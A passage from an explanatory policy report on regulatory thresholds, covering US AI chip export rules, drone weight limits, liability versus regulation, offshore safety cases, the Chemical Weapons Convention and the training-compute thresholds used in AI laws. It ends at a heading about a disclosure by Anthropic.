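The A800 and H800 both failed the first condition. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, passed all three. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 points below the second condition's threshold of 2,400. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, just under the third condition's threshold. Nvidia achieved this by making a chip as large as the H100 but with most of the processing power removed.

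The H20's memory, however, is faster than the H100's. Memory speed matters little in the heaviest stage of training but a lot for *inference*, which is running a finished model, because the chip has to reread the model's parameters from memory for each piece of text it generates. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wanted the H20 banned, calculated that the H20 was 20% faster at inference than the banned H100. Inference has also become part of training, since developers now improve models by having them generate and grade large numbers of answers. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip matching its memory bandwidth or link speed. In July it reversed course and said it would grant the licences.

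### The chip rules in late 2026

In January 2026 the bureau opened the Chinese market to much more powerful chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the threshold above which a chip needs a licence but changed how officials review applications. They had presumed they would refuse any licence for China. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, they now decide case by case, which makes the threshold closer to a trigger than a ceiling in the terms used here.

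The rule names two qualifying chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials seem to have fitted the threshold to products they had already decided to allow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H20, previously the best chip Chinese firms could legally buy, as an estimated six times less powerful than the H200. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before export, which guards against the misreporting that undermined the diesel limits. For each product, a seller may ship at most half as many units to China and Macau as it ships to US customers.

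US rules already covered chips sold to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, but such a company could still rent computing from someone else's data centre abroad. The bureau restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The rule limits the capacity that a data centre may provide to companies based in China and other restricted countries to a total TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, unless the bureau approves more. It treats digitally linked facilities as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings, a kind of clustering problem that the old computer controls never solved.

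The November rule also relies on judgement about countries and customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need licences, because the commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will pass the chips on.

The lower bound for AI is better expressed as the total computing power a country can assemble without American chips than as the speed of its best chip. By the 1995 standard, a limit of 4,800 TPP on a single chip looks too low to be worth enforcing, because outside estimates put the Ascend 910C, which Huawei makes in China, at about 12,000. But that standard concerned weapons work that needed one fast machine, and training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips. A control can still work if China makes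 good chips but too few of them.

### The 249-gram drone

Drone makers responded to a weight limit much as Nvidia did to the chip rules. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration asked a task force of manufacturers, pilots and others which drones were light enough to go unregistered. The task force started from an estimate that a blow of 80 joules to the head is fatal 30% of the time. It then asked how heavy a falling drone must be to hit that hard.

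A falling drone speeds up until air resistance balances its weight. Its energy at that speed is

energy = *m*²*g* ÷ (*C* × *A* × *ρ*)

where *m* is the drone's mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *C* a measure of how streamlined it is, *A* the area it presents to the air and *ρ* the density of the air. The task force assumed a *C* of 0.3 and an area of 0.02 square metres. On those figures, a drone of 250 grams falls at roughly 25 metres per second and lands with roughly 80 joules.

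The task force also estimated how often such a drone would kill someone. It assumed one crash per 100 hours of flight over a city with 10,000 people per square mile, a fifth of them out in the open. A drone covering 0.02 square metres would then be so unlikely to hit anyone that the task force expected less than one death per 20 million flight hours. The agency accepted the result, and since December 2015 hobbyists have had to register drones above 250 grams, except for some months in 2017 after a court struck down the requirement.

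In 2019 DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, released the Mavic Mini, which weighs 249 grams, just under the 250-gram registration threshold in the United States. Other companies followed with models of the same weight. In Japan, where the threshold was then 200 grams, DJI sold a 199-gram version with a smaller battery. DJI's smallest camera drone before the Mavic Mini weighed 300 grams. If a drone's size and shape stay the same, its impact energy when falling at terminal velocity is proportional to the square of its mass, so going from 300 grams to 249 cuts that energy by 31%.

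### When is it evasion?

DJI's response was largely what the task force should have wanted, because a company can get under a weight limit only by making the drone lighter, and a lighter drone does less damage when it falls on someone. The rule encouraged safer designs without requiring them.

But the calculation left out other harms. A 249-gram drone can still collide with a helicopter or film a neighbour's garden, and the police will find it harder to trace if its owner has not registered it. As light drones gained range and better cameras, the exemption became more generous than the task force intended. Japan lowered its threshold to 100 grams in 2022, and since January 2026 Britain has required people to pass a test before flying a drone of 100 grams or more.

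The A800 is closer to gaming the rule. Nvidia reduced the one quantity needed to take the chip out of the rule and left its processing power intact, so Chinese developers lost little. The company broke no law and hid nothing, unlike Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently during tests. A Russian nuclear weapons centre, by contrast, obtained 16 IBM computers in the 1990s by getting around the licence requirement, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Better enforcement might have stopped that sale, but the A800 complied with the rule, so only a better metric could deal with it.

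The H20 is harder to classify. It has 85% less processing power than the H100, a real loss to anyone training a large model from scratch, but it runs models better than the chip it replaced. Nvidia met the requirements regulators set in 2023, but those requirements were too weak. A product designed to fall just within a limit is a useful test of the metric because it shows which harms the metric leaves out.

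### Keeping a number current

Legislators who set thresholds for AI training compute face the same problem that regulators of computer exports faced in the 1990s. Regulators have tried several ways of handling it.

The simplest way to keep a threshold current is to write future increases into the rule. A 2025 chip rule lets exporters use a chip's transistor count as one way to show that it does not need a licence. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* gives the limit as 30 billion, rising to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Companies can plan around a schedule like this, but it depends on an accurate forecast. Goodman and colleagues knew the computer industry well, yet they gave clusters only brief attention in 1995. Four years later, clusters ran at more than four times the 16,000 MTOPS that Goodman's group had projected as a minimum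 for the end of the decade.

An agency that can change the number can respond to what companies do. The bureau replaced its chip metrics a year after the first rule, and it issued the November 2026 rule without asking for public comment. By contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency could not lower the sulphur cap even when it had become irrelevant. But rapid changes also create uncertainty for companies. The government cut off Nvidia's access to the Chinese market for the H20 and restored it within about three months. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, reports that the latest rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers face extra safeguards.

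A review clause requires officials to reconsider a threshold at set times, but not to change it. The Commerce Department promised annual reviews of its supercomputer definition in 1990, yet Goodman and colleagues found that the government tended to delay reviews until industry complained loudly enough. They recommended a review at least every twelve months, using a published method. A January 2025 rule would have limited most countries to a total TPP of 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with yearly reviews of the allowance for later years, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so no review took place.

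Regulators can also define the threshold relative to the best products on the market, so that it moves automatically as those products improve. The original 1984 agreement between the United States and Japan covered a list of roughly the ten fastest computers in the world. Manufacturers disliked it because the governments kept the terms secret and the decisions seemed arbitrary, but a published list would avoid those problems. The 2026 limit on sales to China is also relative, set at half of American shipments.

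A relative threshold, which rises with the fastest computers, suits a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival. An absolute threshold is better for keeping a particular capability out of dangerous hands, as long as the computers that provide it remain hard to buy. A weapons calculation that needs 7,000 MTOPS is just as dangerous after the fastest computer reaches a million MTOPS, but a relative threshold will eventually rise enough to stop restricting computers that can do it.

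## When have rules on outcomes and uses worked, and when have they failed?

A rule that forbids the harm itself does not go out of date as limits on computer speed did. A company that must pay for any damage its product does has the same duty however fast the product becomes. But that duty makes the company careful only if people notice the damage, trace it to its cause and find someone who can pay. In New Zealand in the 1990s, builders working under a code that prescribed results put up tens of thousands of homes whose walls rotted, and many of the firms responsible had disappeared by the time owners found out.

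### When is liability enough?

The economist Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, compared two ways of controlling accidents. A court can make people pay for harm afterwards, or a regulator can set safety requirements in advance. The choice depends on four conditions:

- Who knows more about the risk? A company usually understands its own machines better than an official does, which favours liability. A regulator may know more when learning about a danger takes long research that no single company would pay for.
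- Can the company pay for the harm? If the damage could exceed everything it owns, liability gives it too little reason to be careful.
- Will anyone sue? Victims often don't if the harm is thinly spread, appears decades later or has several possible causes, as with cancers from low doses of radiation.
- What does each system cost to run? Courts deal only with cases where harm has occurred, while inspectors also have to check the many firms that would never have had an accident.

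Knowledge and running costs usually favour liability, while the other two conditions favour regulation. A company that cares only about money will take a precaution if

cost < fall in the chance of an accident × chance of a lawsuit × amount the company can pay

Suppose a factory could have an accident that does $10 million of damage, and spending $40,000 a year would cut the yearly chance from 2% to 1%. The precaution prevents $100,000 of expected damage a year, so it is worth taking. A rich company that is certain to be sued will take it. A company with only $2 million in assets won't, because it saves only $20,000 a year in expected payments. A rich company whose victims sue only three times in ten won't take it either, because it saves only $30,000.

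Courts can correct for harms that never lead to lawsuits by raising damages in the cases they do hear, but they can't collect money a company doesn't have. Compulsory insurance helps if the insurer can identify careless customers and charge them more.

Shavell argues that societies already broadly follow this logic. They leave most everyday accidents to the courts and regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly.

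### New Zealand's leaky buildings

Before 1991, New Zealand builders worked under detailed and inconsistent rules that a government review had criticised for leaving little room for cheaper methods. The Building Act 1991 replaced them with a performance-based code, which May (2004) describes in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*. The code stated broad objectives, such as protecting people's health, and let builders choose how to meet them. A new agency, the Building Industry Authority, published some methods that counted as compliance, but builders could propose others. Owners could have a private certifier, rather than the local council, approve the work, and the council had to accept the certificate. The Act did not require inspections during construction.

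Builders then changed how they made walls. *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002), an inquiry for the Authority, describes a fashion for "Mediterranean" homes with flat plaster finishes, parapets, balconies and no eaves. Builders covered many of these homes in sealed panels with no drainage gap behind them, and framed them in untreated timber. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) points out that the industry made these changes at different times and for different reasons. Together, the changes removed the eaves that had kept rain off the walls, the gap that would have let water drain out, and the treated timber that would have resisted rot. Water that entered through a badly sealed joint now stayed inside and rotted the frame.

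According to the parliamentary inquiry that May cites, neither councils nor private certifiers could judge how the new walls would perform. Developers could build where the council was lenient, or go to a certifier, and approval standards fell. The Authority was also slow to respond to warnings. Philip O'Sullivan, a building consultant, wrote to it about leaks and rot in April 1998, but the Hunn inquiry did not begin until February 2002. The journalist Andrew Laxon estimated in the New Zealand Herald that builders had put up about 40,000 at-risk homes since O'Sullivan's first warning.

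According to Regulatory Toolkit's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the most thorough estimate of the damage came from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers in 2009. It estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes were affected, with a consensus figure of 42,000. Repairing those 42,000 would cost NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices, or about $269,000 each.

New Zealand law let the owners sue any one of the parties at fault for the whole loss. But builders and architects had traded through limited companies, many of which no longer existed, so councils paid most of the bill. The NZ Herald reported in 2009 that about 9,000 homes had passed the ten-year limit for legal claims. Liability therefore failed on three of Shavell's conditions, because the builders did not understand the risk, many of them could not pay, and many owners could no longer sue.

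Many reviewers concluded that performance-based regulation itself had failed, and Parliament moved towards more detailed requirements in 2004. May disagrees with them, because similar walls also leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where building codes were more prescriptive. Vancouver's authorities suspended the method until Canada had updated its code. American owners sued the manufacturers, at least one of which settled. May thinks New Zealand's mistake was letting the problem grow for years because nobody was properly accountable for the results.

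The Hunn inquiry provides some support for this view. It found that large housing companies using well-tried standard designs generally avoided the leaks, although they worked under the same code. The inquiry recommended keeping the performance-based system but adding more prescriptive methods and stronger accountability. Laxon reports that the commission behind the reform considered a compulsory guarantee scheme for houses integral to the reform, but this safeguard never came into effect.

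May's comparison shows that prescriptive codes do not prevent leaks, but the type of rule probably still mattered. An inspector can check on the day whether a wall matches an approved design, but it may take years of rain to find out whether a new design keeps water out. A code that requires walls to keep water out therefore needs a test that predicts whether they will. New Zealand had no adequate test, so its inspectors were approving walls largely on trust.

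The reform may even have done more good than harm. The economist Brent Layton, in an analysis summarised by Zuccollo and Hensen, put the net cost of the leaks at about $1.4 billion in 1991 values. He calculated that a productivity gain of 1.8% a year from the new code would have offset this cost. That is a break-even figure and does not show that the code produced such a gain.

The New Zealand Government's *Building Amendment Bill*, which passed its first reading in July 2026, would make each party liable only for its own share of the damage. Suppose a leak costs $270,000, the builder is 80% responsible and the council 20%, and the builder is bankrupt. Under existing law, the council pays the full $270,000. Under the bill, it would pay $54,000 and the owner would have to cover the other $216,000.

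To fill that gap, the bill requires warranties on most residential projects worth $100,000 or more, with ten years' cover for structural defects, and makes designers carry insurance. But the government could suspend these requirements for up to two years at a time if insurers withdrew. They might, since insurers stopped covering building certifiers during the leaky-homes crisis. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that an earlier government rejected a broader version of the reform in 2014.

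### Why a clean record proves little about rare disasters

New Zealand at least had thousands of rotting walls from which to learn. Nuclear meltdowns and oil-rig explosions are so rare that a regulator cannot judge a plant by counting them. Suppose the regulator wants the chance of a serious accident to be below 1 in 10,000 per plant per year. One plant running for one year is a plant-year, and the industry has completed *n* of them without an accident. If the true yearly rate is *r*, and accidents are independent, the probability of such a clean record is about

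e^(−*rn*)

The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *r* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the bound is

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the industry therefore needs about 30,000 plant-years without an accident. The 103 commercial reactors in the United States when May wrote would have taken about 291 years to accumulate that many. If there is one accident, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n* and the industry needs 47,000 plant-years. Plants also change over such long periods, so the early years provide little evidence about the plants running at the end.

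The threat of a penalty after an accident is also a weak deterrent. A company whose ten plants each have a yearly accident rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times the acceptable level, still has a 90% chance of getting through a decade without an accident. Until one happens, its record looks the same as a safe company's, and by the time one does, the managers who cut the maintenance budget may have left.

A company that causes a disaster may be unable to pay for it. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 killed 11 workers, released about 5 million barrels of oil and cost BP more than $60 billion. According to case studies by the National Academies, only ten of the fifteen companies that operated deepwater production platforms in the Gulf that year had a market value above $10 billion, so at least five could not have paid a bill like BP's.

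Regulators can instead count warning signs, such as gas leaks and near misses, which are common enough to measure. But the National Academies' *Summary Assessment* cautions that these signs may not correlate closely enough with disasters to support an enforceable limit. A limit on reported near misses would also give companies a reason to stop reporting them.

Officials may not want to name an acceptable rate of disaster. In a survey cited by May, only 20% of American officials who help write building codes were comfortable specifying a number for acceptable loss of life.

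### Safety cases and management rules

The usual substitute is a *management-based rule*, the safety-programme type in the National Academies' grid, which requires a company to analyse its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow it. A company breaks the rule by failing to follow its plan, not simply by having an accident.

Offshore oil has the best-known example. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the British North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended replacing detailed technical rules with an approach like the one Norway had adopted after a rig capsized in 1980, killing 123. Since then, the operator of each British installation has had to write a *safety case*, a document that explains why the installation is safe enough to run. The National Academies describe the main steps:

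1. The operator identifies everything that could cause a major accident and assesses the risks.
2. It explains how it will control them and shows that they are "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard much like the ALARA duty for radiation.
3. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, questions the analysis and decides whether to accept it.
4. Inspectors visit to check that the operator is doing what it promised, and the operator reviews the whole document at least every five years.

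Most safety cases run to several hundred pages. They are useful because the operator has to look for dangers particular to its own platform, including combinations of failures that no official has thought of. Britain has also kept many specific requirements. For example, official guidance usually calls for enclosed lifeboats with enough places for 150% of the people on board, unless the operator can justify a different figure.

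The United States required offshore operators to have safety management programmes only after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, although its regulator had proposed such a rule in 2006. Many operators cared more about the paperwork than about putting the programmes into practice, and adopted standard programmes instead of writing their own. The regulator, which had let companies audit themselves, responded by requiring outside auditors. It lacked the expertise to accredit them, so it left that to a body set up by the oil industry's trade association.

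British and American inspectors also work differently. In 2016 about 120 American inspectors carried out more than 20,000 inspections, most lasting a few hours, and worked largely from checklists. They issued nearly 2,400 notices of violations. In 2015 the British regulator made 135 planned inspections, typically by teams of specialists who stayed two or three days. These inspections and the regulator's other investigations found more than 750 problems but led to only 35 enforcement notices, because officials settled most problems by working with the operator. The British approach needs highly skilled staff and a good deal of trust, and the public cannot check the results because safety cases are confidential.

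Little is known about how well management rules prevent disasters. Norway's regulator combines warning signs such as gas leaks and fires into a single index, and by that measure the risk of a major accident fell by about half in a decade. But the fall could have had other causes, such as better equipment, and the index's accuracy depends on how much weight each sign is given. British and Norwegian officials, companies and unions told the National Academies that their approach had made the industry safer, though they conceded that this was hard to measure.

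Death rates are no better as evidence. The British sector averaged about 0.7 deaths a year from 2007 to 2015, against nearly 4 a year in the United States from 2009 to 2016, but only the American figure includes helicopter crashes. Two helicopter crashes, in 2009 and 2013, killed 20 people travelling to or from British installations, and adding them raises the British average to about 2.9. The American figure also includes the 11 Deepwater Horizon deaths, about a third of the total. The National Academies concluded that systematic research is lacking on which types of rule work and under what conditions.

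Management rules are easier to check when the harm is frequent. Since 1997, American meat plants have had to identify the points where contamination could enter and monitor them. Government inspectors also test the meat for salmonella against enforceable limits, so they can see whether a plant's plan is working. Even so, inspectors failed to act on repeated problems at a ConAgra beef plant from January 2001 until the summer of 2002, when the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an *E. coli* outbreak. The limits for *E. coli*, unlike those for salmonella, were not enforceable.

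### The Chemical Weapons Convention

A use rule can apply before anyone is hurt, but someone has to establish what a product is for. That is difficult for poisons, because many have ordinary uses. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and which nearly every country has joined, therefore combines a ban based on purpose with thresholds based on quantity.

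The ban covers every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons or law enforcement. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A government that holds hundreds of tonnes of a poison with no civilian use therefore cannot escape the ban by saying that it means no harm, because the quantity is evidence of its purpose.

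The treaty also sorts chemicals into lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with almost no civilian use. A country may hold at most one tonne of these in total. The thresholds for most other chemicals are triggers rather than ceilings. A factory that exceeds the lower threshold must declare its activity, and one that exceeds the higher threshold is open to routine inspection.

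| Type of chemical | Example | Declare above (tonnes a year) | Inspect above (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Schedule 2 ingredients | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | 1 | 10 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 | 200 |
| Most unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 | 200 |

The ban on purposes covers weapons that the lists leave out. Chlorine is not listed, because the world uses tens of millions of tonnes of it a year to treat water and make plastics, but using it as a weapon is still illegal. In 2023, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, concluded that the Syrian air force had killed 43 people with chlorine in the town of Douma in 2018. The ban also covered the nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury that year, although members did not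 add agents of its type to the lists until 2019.

The thresholds deal with a different problem, which is that inspectors cannot see intentions. A factory making phosgene for plastics may look much like one making it for shells. Because production thresholds determine which factories inspectors may visit, they can check a plant's production and records without first accusing its government of anything. The treaty also lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site it suspects, but no member did so in the first 25 years. Accusing another government is evidently a much bigger step than inspecting a factory based on its tonnage.

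The thresholds miss small quantities. A workshop that makes half a tonne of a Schedule 2 ingredient usually doesn't have to declare it, though that could be plenty for a terrorist. The ban still applies to the workshop, but the police or an intelligence service would have to find it. Governments can also lie in their declarations. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but OPCW inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration for years.

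The treaty's members had nevertheless destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared by July 2023. The ban and the inspectors who watched the destruction contributed more to this result than the industrial thresholds did.

Permitted purposes can create loopholes. In 2002, Russian forces pumped a drug related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of people. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and its members disagreed for years about whether that covered such drugs. In 2021 a majority voted that using these drugs as an aerosol is not consistent with law enforcement. Russia was among those opposed.

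## Does training compute pick out the AI models that need oversight?

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses production thresholds to determine which factories inspectors may routinely visit. Lawmakers use training compute similarly, to select AI models for closer examination. This works only if the models above the threshold include the dangerous ones. In December 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, fell below the compute threshold in California's law.

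### Counting the operations

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. The model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of one, and learns to predict the next. A prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The usual estimate is therefore

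training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and that it had trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and less than half of California's 10^26.

A second method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and by the time they ran. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so a thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^25. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours of H100 time for its model, at roughly 40% of the chip's top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. This gives 4.4 × 10^25, about 16% more than the first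 method. In a study for the European Commission, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest comparing the two methods to check a company's declared figure.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the compute formula counts only those parameters. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the training compute.

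### What counts as training?

The formula suits *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model in other ways, and a law has to specify which of these count.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes many answers to a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Suppose a developer pretrains a model of 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 9 × 10^24 operations. The model then writes 1.5 trillion tokens of answers and learns from all of them. Learning from the answers adds 9 × 10^23 operations, which brings the total to 9.9 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. Writing them took another 3 × 10^23 operations, and if those count, the total is 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

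The AI Act counts training compute broadly. One of its recitals, which explain how to read the law, includes "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". (*Synthetic data* is training text written by a model, and *fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.) The Commission follows this approach in its guidelines of July 2025. It accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure and expects developers to make a first estimate before a large pretraining run begins.

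Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining. They argued that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute, and never more than about 14%, in the large models they knew of. They also argued that other companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model, so the count would need constant updating. Their recommendation was reasonable in 2024, but xAI's presentation of its Grok 4 model in July 2025 showed reinforcement learning taking about as much compute as pretraining. For such a model, counting only pretraining would miss about half the total.

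*Distillation* means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Training a model of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of that output takes only 4.8 × 10^22 operations, but much of the small model's ability comes from the larger one, which may have taken a thousand times as many operations to train. The version of New York's AI safety bill that legislators passed in June 2025 addressed this by covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train.

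Fine-tuning by another company raises a similar problem. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuned models, along with a minimum fine-tuning cost of $10 million. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

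Counts of training compute generally exclude failed runs and experiments. Erben and colleagues would, by default, include all computation that directly contributes to the finished model's parameters, which excludes abandoned runs. DeepSeek's published figures for V3 also leave out its earlier research. But companies learn from such experiments how to train the final model with less compute, so a company that spends heavily on research can have a lower official count.

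The AI Act and California's law count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, whereas the chip export rules account for bit length. An H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so an hour of training on it can count as twice as much compute if the training uses 8-bit operations.

### The thresholds in law

All of the thresholds in the table are triggers for the duties in the last column.

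| Law | Threshold (operations) | Status | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties began in August 2025 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Issued in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | Notify the government, share results of safety tests, report on security |
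| California's SB 53 | 10^26; most duties also require yearly revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26, with a similar revenue test | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

Illinois has since enacted a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states and lists the shared elements of their laws as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California's law inspired the other two. They see the California law's main purpose as producing evidence about AI risks so that legislators can write better laws later.

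The European threshold is more flexible than California's. A developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it that does. The Commission can also change the threshold. California's legislators considered similar flexibility but removed it. Their changes to meet opponents' concerns included excluding models below the compute threshold and deleting the attorney general's power to adjust a definition by regulation, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A state department will instead recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature has to enact them.

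When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 is much less demanding, so misclassifying a model does less damage, but models below the threshold are still exempt from most of its requirements.

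### The case for compute and Hooker's reply

Heim and Koessler begin their argument for using compute as a first filter with *scaling laws*, the regular relationships researchers have found between a model's training compute and how well it predicts text. Models that predict text better tend to have broader abilities. More capable models can do more harm if misused, and their failures matter more because more people will rely on them.

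Compute also has practical advantages. Developers can estimate it in advance, but they can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. A company that rents out computers can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's methods. Developers also cannot easily cheat by using less compute, because with the same methods they would get a weaker model, which is what the regulator wants. The Volkswagen engineers, by contrast, could lower their test results without making the cars cleaner on the road.

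Since compute costs money, a threshold also spares companies that can't afford large runs. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 needs about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. If an hour costs $2, the final training run costs:

- 10^25 operations: about $14 million
- 10^26 operations: about $140 million
- 10^27 operations: about $1.4 billion

Heim and Koessler would use the compute threshold to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would then determine which safeguards a developer needs. A regulator could require precautions before the results are in, but should lift them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

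In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, from earlier in 2024, Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, called existing compute thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that much smaller models soon outperformed, including Meta's Llama 3 8B. By the formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and training Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many.

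Hooker attributed such reversals to better data, better fine-tuning and techniques that help a finished model, such as letting it use tools or work through a problem in steps. These can make a model much more capable with little extra training compute. She also argued that scaling laws predict a model's average error on text, but that nobody can reliably use them to predict when a particular ability will appear. A legislature that sets a threshold of 10^26 is therefore guessing where danger begins. She proposed updating thresholds as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

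Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misdescribed what the laws use compute for. This is a good answer for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers only have some extra work to do. It is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because a pure compute threshold doesn't require anyone to examine them and discover the danger. Heim and Koessler recognised this problem, but expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust.

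### Getting the same ability for less

Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Using models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the requirement halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. If the trend continued, the compute needed to match a 10^26 model fell as follows over the next three years:

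| Halving time | Reduction in three years | Compute needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 23-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 150-fold | 7 × 10^23 |

By the study's central estimate, a developer at the end of 2026 could match a model that needed 10^26 operations at the end of 2023 while staying below even the EU threshold. The range around that estimate is wide, and the study measured how well models predict text, so it leaves out most of what reinforcement learning has added since.

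DeepSeek made R1 in early 2025 by applying reinforcement learning to the model underlying V3, using about 5% as many chip hours as V3's own training. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, V3 had scored 39%. R1 scored 80%, about the same as OpenAI's best public model at the time. Its total training compute was still well under 10^25 operations, the threshold for a presumption of systemic risk under the AI Act. The European Commission could have designated R1 as a systemic risk anyway, but California's law gives regulators no such power.

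A developer can also raise a model's performance after training by letting it compute for longer before it answers. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. With the same training compute but 172 times as much computation for its answers, it scored 87.5%. Erben and colleagues say pretraining compute has become a less reliable guide to ability because of this practice, synthetic data, and training in which models learn from their own attempts. They add that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

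Compute is still relevant, because companies with the largest computers can combine the same improvements with bigger runs. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year, or 64-fold over three years. So the largest runs of any given year should still tend to produce its most capable models, even as last year's abilities take less compute to reach. Erben and colleagues therefore would use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than to track a fixed level of ability. This is close to Hooker's proposal of a moving threshold.

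### Anthropic's disclosure

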